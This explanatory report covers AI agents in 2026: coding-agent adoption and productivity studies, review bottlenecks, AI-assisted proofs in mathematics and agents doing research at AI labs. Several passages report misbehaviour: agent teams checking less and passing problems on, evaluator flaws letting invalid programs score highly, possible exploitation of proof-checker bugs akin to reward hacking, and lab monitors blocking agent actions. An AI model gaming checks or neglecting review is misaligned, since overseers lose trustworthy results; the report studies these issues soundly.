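4. The coordinator combines the changes and runs the tests for the whole program. It sends any failures back to a worker, and sometimes asks another agent to review the code.

Faults tend to appear where the parts connect. In the shop's software, one agent might rewrite the discounts to use pence while another writes invoices that expect pounds. Each part passes its own tests, but a £45 order produces a bill for £4,500. The summaries that workers send back can also omit the detail that would have revealed the problem.

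Teams of agents can also act less safely than a single agent. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan et al., 2026) studied this on software and consulting tasks. Much of the difference came from diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of group members to leave a problem for somebody else. Agents in teams checked less and more often ignored problems or passed them on.

This matters for large coding jobs because developers often add a second agent to catch the first one's mistakes. If the first agent checks less because it has a reviewer, and the reviewer assumes the first agent has already checked, the pair may catch fewer mistakes than one careful agent would. Srinivasan and colleagues found that letting the agents talk in a group chat or criticise each other's work did not reliably help. Teams did better when one agent was explicitly made safety lead, or when the coordinator published a safety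 specification for all of them to follow.

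## How widely coding agents are used, and what they add to finished work, 2026

The large rewrites of 2026 suited agents unusually well, so they are weak evidence about software work in general. How many people use coding agents, how much code the agents produce, and how much more software gets finished as a result are separate questions with very different answers.

### Agents and any AI

Claude Code's revenue growth is good evidence of demand for coding agents. In September 2025, Anthropic put Claude Code's run rate, which scales revenue from a recent period up to a full year, at more than $500 million. By 12 February 2026 it was over $2.5 billion, according to an Anthropic statement quoted by Willison (2026). Both the run rate and the number of weekly users had at least doubled since the start of January.

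Most later figures cover the whole company. Anthropic's total run rate passed $47 billion in late May, and SiliconANGLE (2026) names Claude Code as a main contributor. Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing shows half-year revenue of $16.3 billion (Nolan, 2026). Sacra's *Anthropic* estimates a run rate of $80 billion at the end of October. These totals include chatbot subscriptions and sales of models to other companies, so they overstate what Anthropic earns from its coding agent. The Claude Code figure leaves out other companies' coding agents that run on Claude models.

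The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) cites the February figure as a sign that coding agents had "exploded in usefulness and popularity". The figure is better evidence of popularity than of usefulness. Sacra reports that 79% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from usage-based charges, so a customer who gives agents longer jobs pays more even if the number of users and the value of the results stay the same.

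Government and Gallup surveys cover far more people, but they ask about AI of any kind. About a quarter of US businesses used AI, according to Census Bureau figures that Fortune reported in December 2026 in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*. Among computing and publishing firms, a group that includes many software makers, the share was above 60%. In Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026), 53% of US employees said they used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% said they used it daily.

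| Measure | Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code run rate, February 2026 | Over $2.5 billion | One coding agent |
| Commits on GitHub written by Claude Code, early 2026 | About 4% | One coding agent |
| US businesses using AI, late 2026 | About 25% | Any AI |
| Computing and publishing firms using AI | Over 60% | Any AI |
| US employees using AI at work at least a few times a year | 53% | Any AI |
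| US employees using AI at work daily | 16% | Any AI |

The 53% includes employees who use a chatbot only once every few months, for example to reword an email. The share who hand work to an agent must be lower, but neither survey includes that figure.

### METR's second trial

In METR's early 2025 trial, AI made experienced developers 19% slower. METR started a second trial with newer tools in August 2025 and published the results in February 2026 (METR, 2026). The 57 developers submitted more than 800 tasks from their own open-source projects, and METR again decided at random whether they could use AI on each one.

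| Developers | Working time with AI | Confidence interval | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 from the first trial | 18% less | 38% less to 9% more | 1.2x |
| 47 new recruits | 4% less | 15% less to 9% more | 1.04x |

The last column converts time into uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up work. A task that takes 82% as long with AI is done about 1.2 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.82). Both intervals are consistent with AI having no effect.

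METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low, because the developers who expected the most from AI tended not to take part. More developers than before refused to do half of their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made recruitment harder. Of the developers who took part, 30–50% said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

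Suppose a developer has ten one-hour tasks, and AI halves the time for four of them and makes no difference to the rest. AI then cuts the total from ten hours to eight, an uplift of 1.25x. If the developer withholds those four tasks from the trial, the trial will show no uplift.

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) estimates how much the missing tasks and developers matter. Under assumptions chosen to favour a large effect, it estimates a speedup of about 20%, compared with 6% for the trial overall. The missing data could therefore hide most of the gain, but even under these assumptions, the gain would fall far short of doubling developers' speed.

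Some developers also found it hard to say how long a task had taken, because they worked on something else while an agent ran. METR is considering shorter, better-paid experiments and trials in which everyone gets the same fixed tasks.

People's own estimates are much higher. In a separate survey of 349 technical workers, METR (2026) found that the median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI. Median estimates of how much more valuable their work had become ranged from 1.4x to 2x, depending on the question's wording. Speed and value can differ because AI changes what people choose to do. For example, a researcher might quickly build an interactive data display that would have taken far longer by hand, even though the project hardly needed one.

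Even the lower estimates may be too high. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and METR's own staff, who knew how badly developers had misjudged their speed in the first trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. METR also examined seven people who claimed gains of 10x or more on at least two questions about value. Two of them had public work that METR could see, and it concluded that both had overstated their gains.

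### A company that set out to double its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The company paid for Cursor and Claude Code and set no limits on their use.

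The company reached the goal in the tenth month. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09x. To isolate the effect of AI, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after they started using it, then subtracted the change among developers whose AI use stayed the same over those months. Their main estimate is 1.46x. The rest of the increase occurred among all developers at about the same time, so the researchers could not separate the effect of better AI models from other causes. They therefore estimate that AI multiplied the company's output by between about 1.5 and 2.09.

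The gain could be smaller than the lower end of the range. Two alternative methods put the average effect of starting to use AI at about 14% and 18%, and neither result was statistically significant at the 5% level. He and colleagues argue that these methods understate a gain that grows with use. Their main estimate is that output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI and increased further as they used it more. The heaviest users roughly tripled their output and the lightest gained nothing, although productive developers may simply have found more uses for AI.

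AI raised output by 44% in projects created since 2022. In older projects the increase was only 12%, which could be due to chance. This is consistent with METR's first trial, whose developers worked on large, mature projects.

Staff under pressure to produce more pull requests apparently did not split their work into smaller pieces. The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, and the number of new features and bug fixes rose faster than the total number of pull requests. This does not show that the added features were worth having.

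The number of pull requests tripled across the company, but the number of human reviewers grew by only half, so each reviewer had twice as many to handle. The company responded mainly by automating reviews. The share of pull requests that received an AI review rose from about 19% to 84%, while the share reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%. The share that received a written review comment from a person fell from 39% to 21%.

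The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality. But this measure doesn't account for bugs that appear much later or code that becomes hard to maintain.

Spending on Claude Code rose about 20-fold, from $42 per developer per month in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026, while pull requests per developer rose about 1.7-fold. For comparison, *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026) reports that business users of Claude who do not write code cost their employers less than $75 a month on average.

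Other projects have had similar trouble with reviews. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), a survey with 239 valid responses, 77.8% of respondents reported having more pull requests to review since AI-written ones became common. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found traces of AI in 17% of pull requests to the open-source AI projects it examined by the end of the period studied. People reviewed these less often than other pull requests, by a median of 8.1 percentage points. Weighting the results by contributor eliminated the gap, so a few prolific contributors may account for it.

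### From code to releases

He and colleagues counted pull requests, which come before a finished product. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed the work further in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, using records from more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from exactly a year earlier, because people who seemed not to use AI in 2025 might have been using it privately. The table gives the change 21 to 30 weeks after adoption.

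| Output | Autocomplete | Agents used interactively | Background agents | All three together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% | +658% | 17.3x |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | +36% | +109% | +34% | 2.8x |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +72% | 2.5x |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% | 1.5x |
| Releases (published versions) | +10% | +20% | Not estimated | 1.3x |

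The 2.8x for commits is the 180% increase in coding activity often quoted from this study. It adds together separate estimates for the three kinds of tool, and the autocomplete estimate comes from people who adopted it in 2022. The total for releases leaves out any contribution from background agents, so it may be too low.

Averages also give equal weight to someone who makes one commit a week and someone who makes a hundred. Interactive agents raised commits by 217% among the least active quarter of developers and by 62% among the most active, so total output rose by less than the average suggests. People also tend to adopt new tools when they are about to start a busy period, which could inflate the estimated effect. Demirer and colleagues checked this with Docker, a programming tool that does not use AI, and found a lasting 23% rise in commits after developers adopted it. Even if all of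 that rise were due to timing, most of the effect of agents would remain.

The gains were smaller still when measured by how much people used new software. Demirer and colleagues examined Apple's App Store, Google Play, the Chrome Web Store and SourceForge. The number of new apps rose overall from mid-2025, sharply in the Apple and Chrome stores, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the four. The new apps may be poor, or people may need longer to find them. The study does not cover software that companies write for internal use, which doesn't need to find customers.

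### The review bottleneck

If only one part of a job gets faster, the other parts limit the total gain. For example, a project might take 20 days, with 10 for writing code and 10 for everything else, such as deciding what to build, reviewing the code and releasing it.

| | Writing | Everything else | Total | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 10 days | 10 days | 20 days | 1x |
| Writing ten times faster | 1 day | 10 days | 11 days | 1.8x |
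| Writing takes no time | 0 days | 10 days | 10 days | 2x |
| Writing ten times faster, the rest 20% slower | 1 day | 12 days | 13 days | 1.5x |
| Writing ten times faster, the rest twice as fast | 1 day | 5 days | 6 days | 3.3x |

Once writing the code takes only one day, even a perfect coding agent can save at most one more day. The fourth row is a realistic possibility. He and his colleagues found that AI-written pull requests took about 20% longer to merge after their first human review than other pull requests of similar size by the same developer.

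Demirer and colleagues describe the same problem with a model in which each stage combines the previous stage's output with human effort. They estimate the elasticity of substitution between the two, which measures how easily one can replace the other, at 0.25. At zero, extra code would be useless without extra review, and above one, plentiful code could largely make up for a lack of review. If the amount of code grows by a factor *A* and human effort at the next stage stays the same, the next stage's output grows by:

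(θ × A⁻³ + 1 − θ)^(−1/3)

Here θ is the percentage by which the next stage's output initially rises for each 1% increase in code. If θ is 0.5, doubling the code raises the next stage's output by 21%, and ten times as much code raises it by 26%. Even an unlimited amount would raise it by hardly more than 26%.

This is much less than the 1.8x in the project example because the formula does not account for people moving to the work that is causing delays. In the example, a developer who finishes writing code nine days early can spend those days reviewing or planning the next project. How much the gap between code and releases closes therefore depends partly on how companies reorganise their work.

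### Whether the gap will close

One view is that the gap is temporary. He and colleagues point out that computers raised productivity from the 1970s to the 1990s only where companies also changed how they worked. Something similar had happened earlier with electric motors in factories. The company He and colleagues studied began such a change within a year by automating much of its reviewing, and some managers returned to writing code. Releases also take time, and in Demirer and colleagues' data they rose gradually after developers adopted agents. Agents could ease the bottleneck directly by writing code that needs less checking or by taking over more of the later stages.

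The opposing view is that the remaining work is hard to hand over to agents. Someone still has to decide which features are worth building, and customers have limited time to try new products. Dropping human review saves time, but if automated reviewers miss faults that people would have caught, the company will have to spend time on repairs later.

Studies disagree about why the gains grow. Demirer and colleagues found that commits rose sharply among early users of Claude Code after Claude Opus 4.5 came out, which they attribute mainly to better models. A study by He and colleagues at one company found that gains grew with each developer's use of AI, and that AI users did not pull further ahead of non-users after a new model came out. But few developers at the company were still working without AI by then, so the comparison was imprecise.

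Code review does not look like a permanent limit on finished work, because one company relieved much of the pressure on its reviewers within months. Lack of demand for the extra software could last longer, and faster review would not fix it.

Better evidence would come from tracking the same teams' code, releases, serious faults and customer use for several years. Companies could introduce automated review in some teams before others. If releases then caught up with code in the first teams, without more faults a year later, reorganisation would be closing the gap. If code kept growing while releases or customer use stayed flat, the limit would be choosing what to build or finding people who want it. Apps released in app stores in late 2025 offer an earlier test, because they have now had a year to find users, and Demirer and colleagues counted only their first three months.

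## Research agents in mathematics and science, 2025 to 2026

The deep research products of early 2025 collected and summarised existing findings, while two Google systems from the same period were meant to produce new ones. The AI co-scientist, introduced in February 2025, proposes scientific hypotheses, which people then have to test in a laboratory. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind released that May, writes programs that solve problems in mathematics and engineering, and a computer can score its output within moments.

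### How AlphaEvolve works

AlphaEvolve imitates natural selection. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes a population of programs, each representing a possible solution, which a language model varies and an evaluator scores. Take the problem of placing 20 points in a square with sides of length 1 so that the closest two points are as far apart as possible:

1. A mathematician describes the problem in words, supplies a simple starting program and writes the evaluator. Here the score is the smallest distance between any two points. The starting program arranges the points in five rows of four, which scores 0.25.
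2. AlphaEvolve selects some of the better programs so far and puts them in a prompt.
3. The language model writes altered versions. One of them shifts every second row sideways by half a gap and narrows the gaps so that the rows still fit.
4. AlphaEvolve runs the new programs and the evaluator scores them. The shifted rows score about 0.286.
5. The best programs that work correctly join the population, and the cycle starts again from step 2.

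*Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) explains that AlphaEvolve preserves some variety among its programs, for example by letting groups of them evolve separately. It does this because keeping only the highest-scoring program would soon make all the programs resemble one another.

Most of the model's suggestions can be bad without spoiling the result, because AlphaEvolve drops programs that score badly, whereas Auto-GPT built on its mistakes. This protection depends on the evaluator. If the mathematician forgot to require that the points stay inside the square, a program could place them far apart outside it and get a very high score. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts using AlphaEvolve spent many months finding the hidden constraints and the scoring rules that led it to valid solutions.

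By late May 2025 a team of mathematicians had tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), it improved slightly on the best known solution to 23 of them, matched it on 36 and fell short on the other 8. Javier Gómez-Serrano, a member of the team, said that an expert might have obtained any one of the results in a few months. But AlphaEvolve let one small team work on dozens of problems in different areas.

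### How the AI co-scientist ranks hypotheses

The co-scientist also generates many candidates and keeps the best, but it has no evaluator that measures whether a candidate is correct. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (2025) describes how the system divides the work among several agents. After a scientist sets a research goal, one agent writes hypotheses, another reviews them, and a third runs a tournament that compares them in pairs. When the hypotheses stop improving, another agent rewrites or combines the top-ranked ones. At the end, the scientist receives a report.

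The co-scientist's tournament uses ratings like the Elo system in chess, according to *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of such systems. In chess, a player rated 200 points above an opponent should score about 76%, and ratings change more after a surprising result than after an expected one. The rules of chess determine who wins, but a language model judges the co-scientist's hypotheses, so a persuasive but false one can come first.

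People then have to test the leading hypotheses. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) reports that researchers tested some of the drugs the co-scientist suggested for acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer, on cells outside the body (in vitro). Such a test can show that a drug affects cancer cells, but not that it helps patients.

### The unit distance problem

AlphaEvolve's improvements in 2025 were mostly small, but in 2026 AI models settled famous problems. On 20 May, OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved the mathematician Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs among *n* points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart.

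| Arrangement | Pairs exactly one unit apart |
|---|---|
| Points in a line | n − 1 |
| Ordinary square grid | About 2n |
| Erdős's rescaled grid | About n^(1 + C/log log n), where C is a constant |
| The OpenAI model's arrangement | At least n^(1 + δ) for infinitely many n, where δ is fixed and above zero |
| Upper limit, proved in 1984 | A constant times n^(4/3) |

Erdős's grid works because some numbers are the sum of two squares in more than one way. For example, 65 = 1² + 8² = 4² + 7², so moving 1 step across and 8 up covers the same distance, √65, as moving 4 across and 7 up. A point well inside the grid has 16 neighbours at that distance, counting every direction. Shrinking the grid until √65 becomes 1 therefore gives about 8n pairs at distance 1, instead of 2n. Some larger numbers can be written as such sums in more ways, but the gain grows so slowly that the extra term in the exponent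 shrinks towards zero as n increases. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do fundamentally better.

The model replaced the grid with points from number fields, more complicated number systems, of ever higher dimension. These contain far more steps of length exactly 1, and projecting the points onto a flat surface preserves enough of these steps to beat the grid. The model's reasoning included the line "Number fields deserve a closer look". Mathematicians knew most of the ingredients, but most experts had believed the conjecture and had little reason to look for a counterexample there.

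OpenAI's staff had given the model a collection of Erdős's problems as a test. It produced the mathematics "in one shot", according to *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture* by Alon, Bloom and colleagues, and people then used Codex to improve the write-up. The nine mathematicians checked the argument and published a simpler version. One of them, Will Sawin, later showed that δ can be 0.014. The result is important because it refutes the conjecture. The arrangements it supplies are not much denser, since n^0.014 is only about 1.2 for a million points.

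OpenAI had not trained the model specifically for mathematics or given it a scaffold for searching through proof strategies. The disproof is therefore better evidence of how well a model can reason than of what an agent's loop of actions adds.

### The Jacobian conjecture

The next famous conjecture to be resolved was the Jacobian conjecture, which was disproved in July with a result that fits in a few lines. A polynomial map turns one set of numbers into another using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. Its Jacobian determinant measures how much it stretches the space around each point. If the determinant is not zero at a point, the map can be reversed nearby. The conjecture, which dates in its current form from 1939, was that if the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, the whole map can be reversed.

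Akhil Mathew, a mathematician at the University of Chicago, suggested the problem to Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic and Harvard. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* (2026) recounts that Claude Fable 5 worked on it during the football World Cup final on 19 July. With u = 1 + xy, the map it found turns (x, y, z) into three new numbers:

- u³z + y²u(4 + 3xy)
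- y + 3xu²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
- 2x − 3x²y − x³z

The determinant is −2 everywhere, but the map sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all to (−1/4, 0, 0), so the output doesn't determine which point it came from. At the second point, for example, the third formula gives 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0, and the rest can also be checked by hand. The day after Alpöge's announcement, Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz also confirmed the counterexample with Isabelle, a program for checking proofs (*Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, 2026).

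Finding the map was much harder. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), Terence Tao counts 1,329 equations that must all hold at once, and only 120 adjustable numbers per formula in a general map of this kind. A blind search would almost certainly have failed.

Mathew told Fortune that one could check the answer but that it would be nice to have a story behind it. Mathematicians soon worked out much of that story. As Tao explains, a cubic polynomial with three different roots can be split into a linear factor and a quadratic factor in three ways, one for each choice of root in the linear factor. The map is a disguised version of multiplying the two factors, so three inputs give the same output. Tao still found one step of the construction hard to explain geometrically. The conjecture remains open in two dimensions.

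### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, is about the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, which are the inputs at which the function equals zero. These zeros determine how the prime numbers are distributed. The hypothesis is that all the zeros that matter for the primes lie on one line. If they do, the number of primes up to any size stays as close as possible to the value given by a known formula.

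*Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (Anthropic, August 2026) describes how an unreleased version of Claude failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis but proved that at least 67.2% of the zeta function's nontrivial zeros lie on the critical line. The previous record was 41.6%. Jarred Sumner, who had used Claude to rewrite Bun and is not a mathematician, asked the model to "take a real stab" at the hypothesis. Claude tried 650 ideas without success. Sumner told it to try again, and it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 subagents, which ran thousands of numerical checks and reviewed one another's work. Sumner mostly sent encouragement. Two mathematicians at Anthropic studied the argument, two outside experts examined the paper, and Claude and another staff member wrote a version that a computer could check. Anthropic did not expect the method to lead to a full proof.

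A full proof came on 20 November, this time with an expert closely involved. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Alpöge's statement on how he and Claude divided the work. Alpöge had the idea of combining two approaches that worked in a simplified setting, and he found the corresponding setting for the real problem. Claude then did most of the work to complete the proof, and by his account it "far outpaced me near the finish line".

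Alpöge released the proof as about 17 million lines in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. Written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, according to Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*. No mathematician could read that in a reasonable time, but within a day the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct. They had established four things:

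- **The statement is right.** Experts had already reviewed the formal version of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics.
- **The code compiles.** Dozens of people built it without errors.
- **It proves that statement.** Two separate tools compared the theorem with the one in Mathlib.
- **The proof is valid.** Several checking programs, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted every step.

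The last check guards against something like reward hacking, since an agent could in principle exploit a bug in a proof checker instead of proving the theorem. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) describes a spike in 2026 in the number of such bugs that people found with help from AI models, but had not seen an agent try to exploit one without being asked. Breitner had recently written a checker that has been proven unable to accept a false proof, and this checker was among those that accepted Alpöge's proof.

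Five days later, Luke Sernau, working with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a version of about 76,000 lines. Rubinstein checked it the next day, according to *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026). Rubinstein was also using several AI models to write a guide to the proof for human readers. By 22 November the draft guide had reached 265 pages, and much of the argument still had to be explained.

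### One case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture

In early December, Google DeepMind posted a proof about factorisation. AI agents did nearly all the work, including the formal check. A whole number splits into primes in only one way, but this can fail in larger number systems. If √−5 is included, for example, 6 equals both 2 × 3 and (1 + √−5) × (1 − √−5). A structure called the class group measures how badly unique factorisation fails.

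The 5-torsion of a class group consists of the elements whose fifth power is the group's neutral element. Its size is often 1, because only the neutral element qualifies, and otherwise it is 5, 25 or a higher power of 5. Henri Cohen and Hendrik Lenstra predicted in 1984 that the average size would be exactly 2 across imaginary quadratic fields, the number systems built from the square root of a negative whole number. If only sizes 1 and 5 occurred, an average of 2 would mean that a quarter of these fields had 5-torsion of size 5.

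Their conjecture makes the same prediction for every odd prime. Mathematicians had proved it for 3 in 1971, but for 5 they could not even show that the average stayed below a fixed limit, according to the Chinese outlet 新智元 in *谷歌隐藏版Gemini 4 攻破菲奖级数论难题！261页论文通过Lean验证* (2026). Two teams of agents, Cogentic and Aletheia2, worked on the problem with an internal version of Gemini 4. The mathematician Carlo Pagano, the only human collaborator, guided them. Faisal (2026) reports in *DeepMind Says Gemini 4 Agents Proved a 42-Year-Old Maths Conjecture* that Cogentic generated the arguments and translated the main theorems into Lean, which accepted them. The main paper has 191 pages. A 70-page companion paper on the 3-torsion shows that a fixed share of quadratic fields have a class group whose size is divisible by 3.

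### How much people contributed

The amount of human guidance in these projects does not follow a simple trend. In May, OpenAI's model needed only the unit distance problem itself. In October, OpenAI released 377 results, most of them from a single prompt, according to Torres's summary of Quanta Magazine's coverage. The Riemann proof in November, however, involved repeated guidance from an expert. Harder problems may need more guidance even as models improve.

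Credit can also be disputed. In September an internal OpenAI model proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can break down. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reports that rumours about the proof's origins had circulated among mathematicians before OpenAI announced it. OpenAI denied all the allegations.

An agent may depend on techniques that people developed even when nobody guides the mathematics. According to Anthropic, Claude's August result on the zeta function drew heavily on recent work by several number theorists and on a 2000 paper by Enrico Bombieri. Claude's contribution was to find that combining them gave a higher bound.

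### Why mathematics moved faster than laboratory science

A proof contains everything needed to check it. Nine mathematicians could confirm the unit distance result by reading the proof, without collecting any data. Lean can also check arguments too long for anyone to read. In both cases, a wrong idea wastes little more than computing time and some attention.

A laboratory test of a drug needs cells, chemicals, equipment and staff, and researchers have to wait for the cells to grow. Claude's first 650 ideas about the Riemann hypothesis failed before it found its result about the zeros. If each had needed a two-week experiment, testing them one after another would have taken 25 years. A laboratory could run many experiments at once, but it would still have to pay for each one.

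When results are easy to check, an agent can also correct itself as it works. The Brief's *AI finally solves some math problems mathematicians couldn't* (2026) describes an agent by Tsoukalas and colleagues in which a language model proposes steps and Lean checks each one. The agent solved nine of Erdős's open problems. It uses the same loop as a coding agent, with a proof checker in place of the tests. The checker can also supply rewards for reinforcement learning, which removes the obstacle that led DeepSeek to leave proofs out of R1's training.

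Checking a proof cannot show whether the theorem was worth proving or whether anyone has learned from it. Andrew Blumberg of Columbia University, quoted in Smithsonian Magazine, compared the Jacobian result to a tablet from heaven announcing that cancer can be cured, without explaining how. Thomas Bloom was more positive about the unit distance proof, giving "a moderated yes" on whether it had improved mathematicians' understanding. The proof showed that number theory was more useful for such problems than they had suspected.

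### Agents that plan experiments

Laboratory agents in 2026 still mostly planned experiments and analysed the results rather than carrying out the experiments themselves. Robin, from the research organisation FutureHouse, combines agents that search the literature with agents that analyse data. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* describes how Robin proposes a hypothesis, suggests an experiment, interprets the result and revises the hypothesis. This resembles a coding agent's loop, except that one step is a biological experiment, so each pass takes at least as long as the experiment.

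*From Scientific Observations to Mechanisms* (October 2026) offers some of the best evidence on how reliable the planning is. Its benchmark has 300 tasks drawn from 244 papers and 150 datasets. In each task, an agent must propose a mechanism that could explain a set of observations. The paper tests twelve configurations of general-purpose agents, which differ in the model, the scaffold and whether the agent has extra scientific instructions. Each agent had up to 30 minutes per task.

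The agents returned a valid output on 214 to 289 of the tasks, so 4–29% of attempts failed before the hypothesis could be judged. This failure rate does not include wrong hypotheses. The benchmark also scores blank answers and hypotheses taken from other tasks, to check that high scores depend on what an agent proposed.

Error rates for physical experiments are harder to obtain. *Autonomous Research Agents* notes that laboratory work supported some of the co-scientist's hypotheses. It treats this as rare among systems that generate ideas, since most only have another model judge an idea's novelty. These successes alone do not give a success rate. To measure one, researchers would have to choose hypotheses by a fixed rule, test all of them and publish the failures. They would also need to test human experts' ideas in the same way for comparison, because most of those fail too.

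Outside reviewers found that 42% of the experiments run by The AI Scientist, a 2024 system, failed. That rate is a useful warning about agents that run their own experiments on a computer, but current agents write much better code, so fewer of their experiments should crash, though the experiments can still be badly designed.

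## Agents doing AI research at the leading laboratories, 2026

Machine learning experiments are programs, so an AI company can hand much more of its research to agents than a drug company can. In 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published figures on how they used AI in their own work. Anthropic also let METR examine whether using AI had sped up Anthropic's progress.

### Code written by Claude

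Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code contributions in September 2026, according to the company's securities filing, as reported in Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026). In June, Tom's Hardware reported that Claude wrote over 80% of the company's merged code. Engineers increasingly tell Claude what to write, then review the result. The 90% figure is a share of all code, so a routine test counts as much as an equally long piece of difficult training software.

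Anthropic also reported that its engineers contributed eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. *When AI builds itself* calls this "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". According to the filing, daily code per engineer in the third quarter was more than 45 times the 2024 level. The two figures use different baseline periods, so they can't be compared directly to measure growth between the two quarters.

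Tests measured the models' abilities more directly. Tom's Hardware reports that Claude succeeded at 76% of Anthropic's hardest and least-specified coding tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Anthropic also asks each new model to speed up a piece of training code. Claude Opus 4 made the code roughly three times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. This work is useful to an AI company, and it suits agents well because every attempt can be scored by timing the code.

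### Research led by Claude

Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. The company published the figure in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, along with measures of how it supervises agents and divides its computing power.

The estimate uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, no AI involvement, to AL5, where AI works entirely alone. Claude "leads" a task at AL4, which means that it does most of the work from a general instruction while a person only supervises. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) describes how Anthropic applied the scale:

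1. It sampled about 15,000 model development tasks from July's work records, workplace chat and other documents.
2. It sorted them into 542 categories, some broad and some narrow. The narrowest level had 378.
3. Claude investigated how staff did each kind of task and how much AI contributed.
4. A separate Claude model assigned the level of automation.

None of the work reached AL5, but more than 90% was at least a collaboration between Claude and a person. Because 26% is the share above a cut-off, it can rise quickly when many tasks move from just below the cut-off to just above it. The increase since February is therefore good evidence that Claude's role has grown, but it does not show that Claude became 26 times as useful. A Claude model also classified each task as above or below the cut-off, and a consistent bias in its ratings could shift many categories at once.

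Software does most of the supervision of these agents and passes only a few cases to people. In August, Anthropic's live monitoring system examined more than a billion agent decisions and blocked about one in 47,000. A second system reviews finished work and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, of which people read about 50.

### OpenAI's research intern

Sam Altman said in October 2025 that OpenAI aimed to have an automated AI research intern by September 2026 and a true automated AI researcher by March 2028. He warned that the company might fail completely at these goals. He did not define "intern" in a testable way, which makes it hard to judge whether the September goal is met.

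LessWrong user dprkay interprets one of OpenAI's published graphs of its researchers' AI use as showing that token spending by a researcher at the 90th percentile doubled between 10 July and 15 August, to about $7,500 a day (*dprkay's Shortform*, 2026). At that rate, the researcher would spend about $1.9 million over 250 working days. If the graph uses the prices that customers pay, OpenAI's own costs may be far lower, and dprkay also considers the case where they are a tenth as high.

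Even a tenth would be about $190,000 a year for one researcher's agents, so OpenAI evidently considered them valuable. But spending on tokens does not show that the agents could also take a research question, work on it for weeks and come back with a result that a supervisor trusts, as an intern can.

### Google DeepMind's steady trend

In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), the laboratory's internal capabilities index had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which Google DeepMind credited to more computing power and organisational investment.

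In an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of Google DeepMind's leaders, called recursive self-improvement (AI that helps to build its successors) a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

The two statements can both be true. Progress normally gets harder as researchers use up the easy ideas, so AI could contribute a great deal and still only maintain the old pace. A company can also release models more often without each year's total improvement getting larger. But Kavukcuoglu gave no measurement comparable to the October index, so the October report is the better evidence on whether Google DeepMind had sped up.

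### METR's 11 weeks at Anthropic

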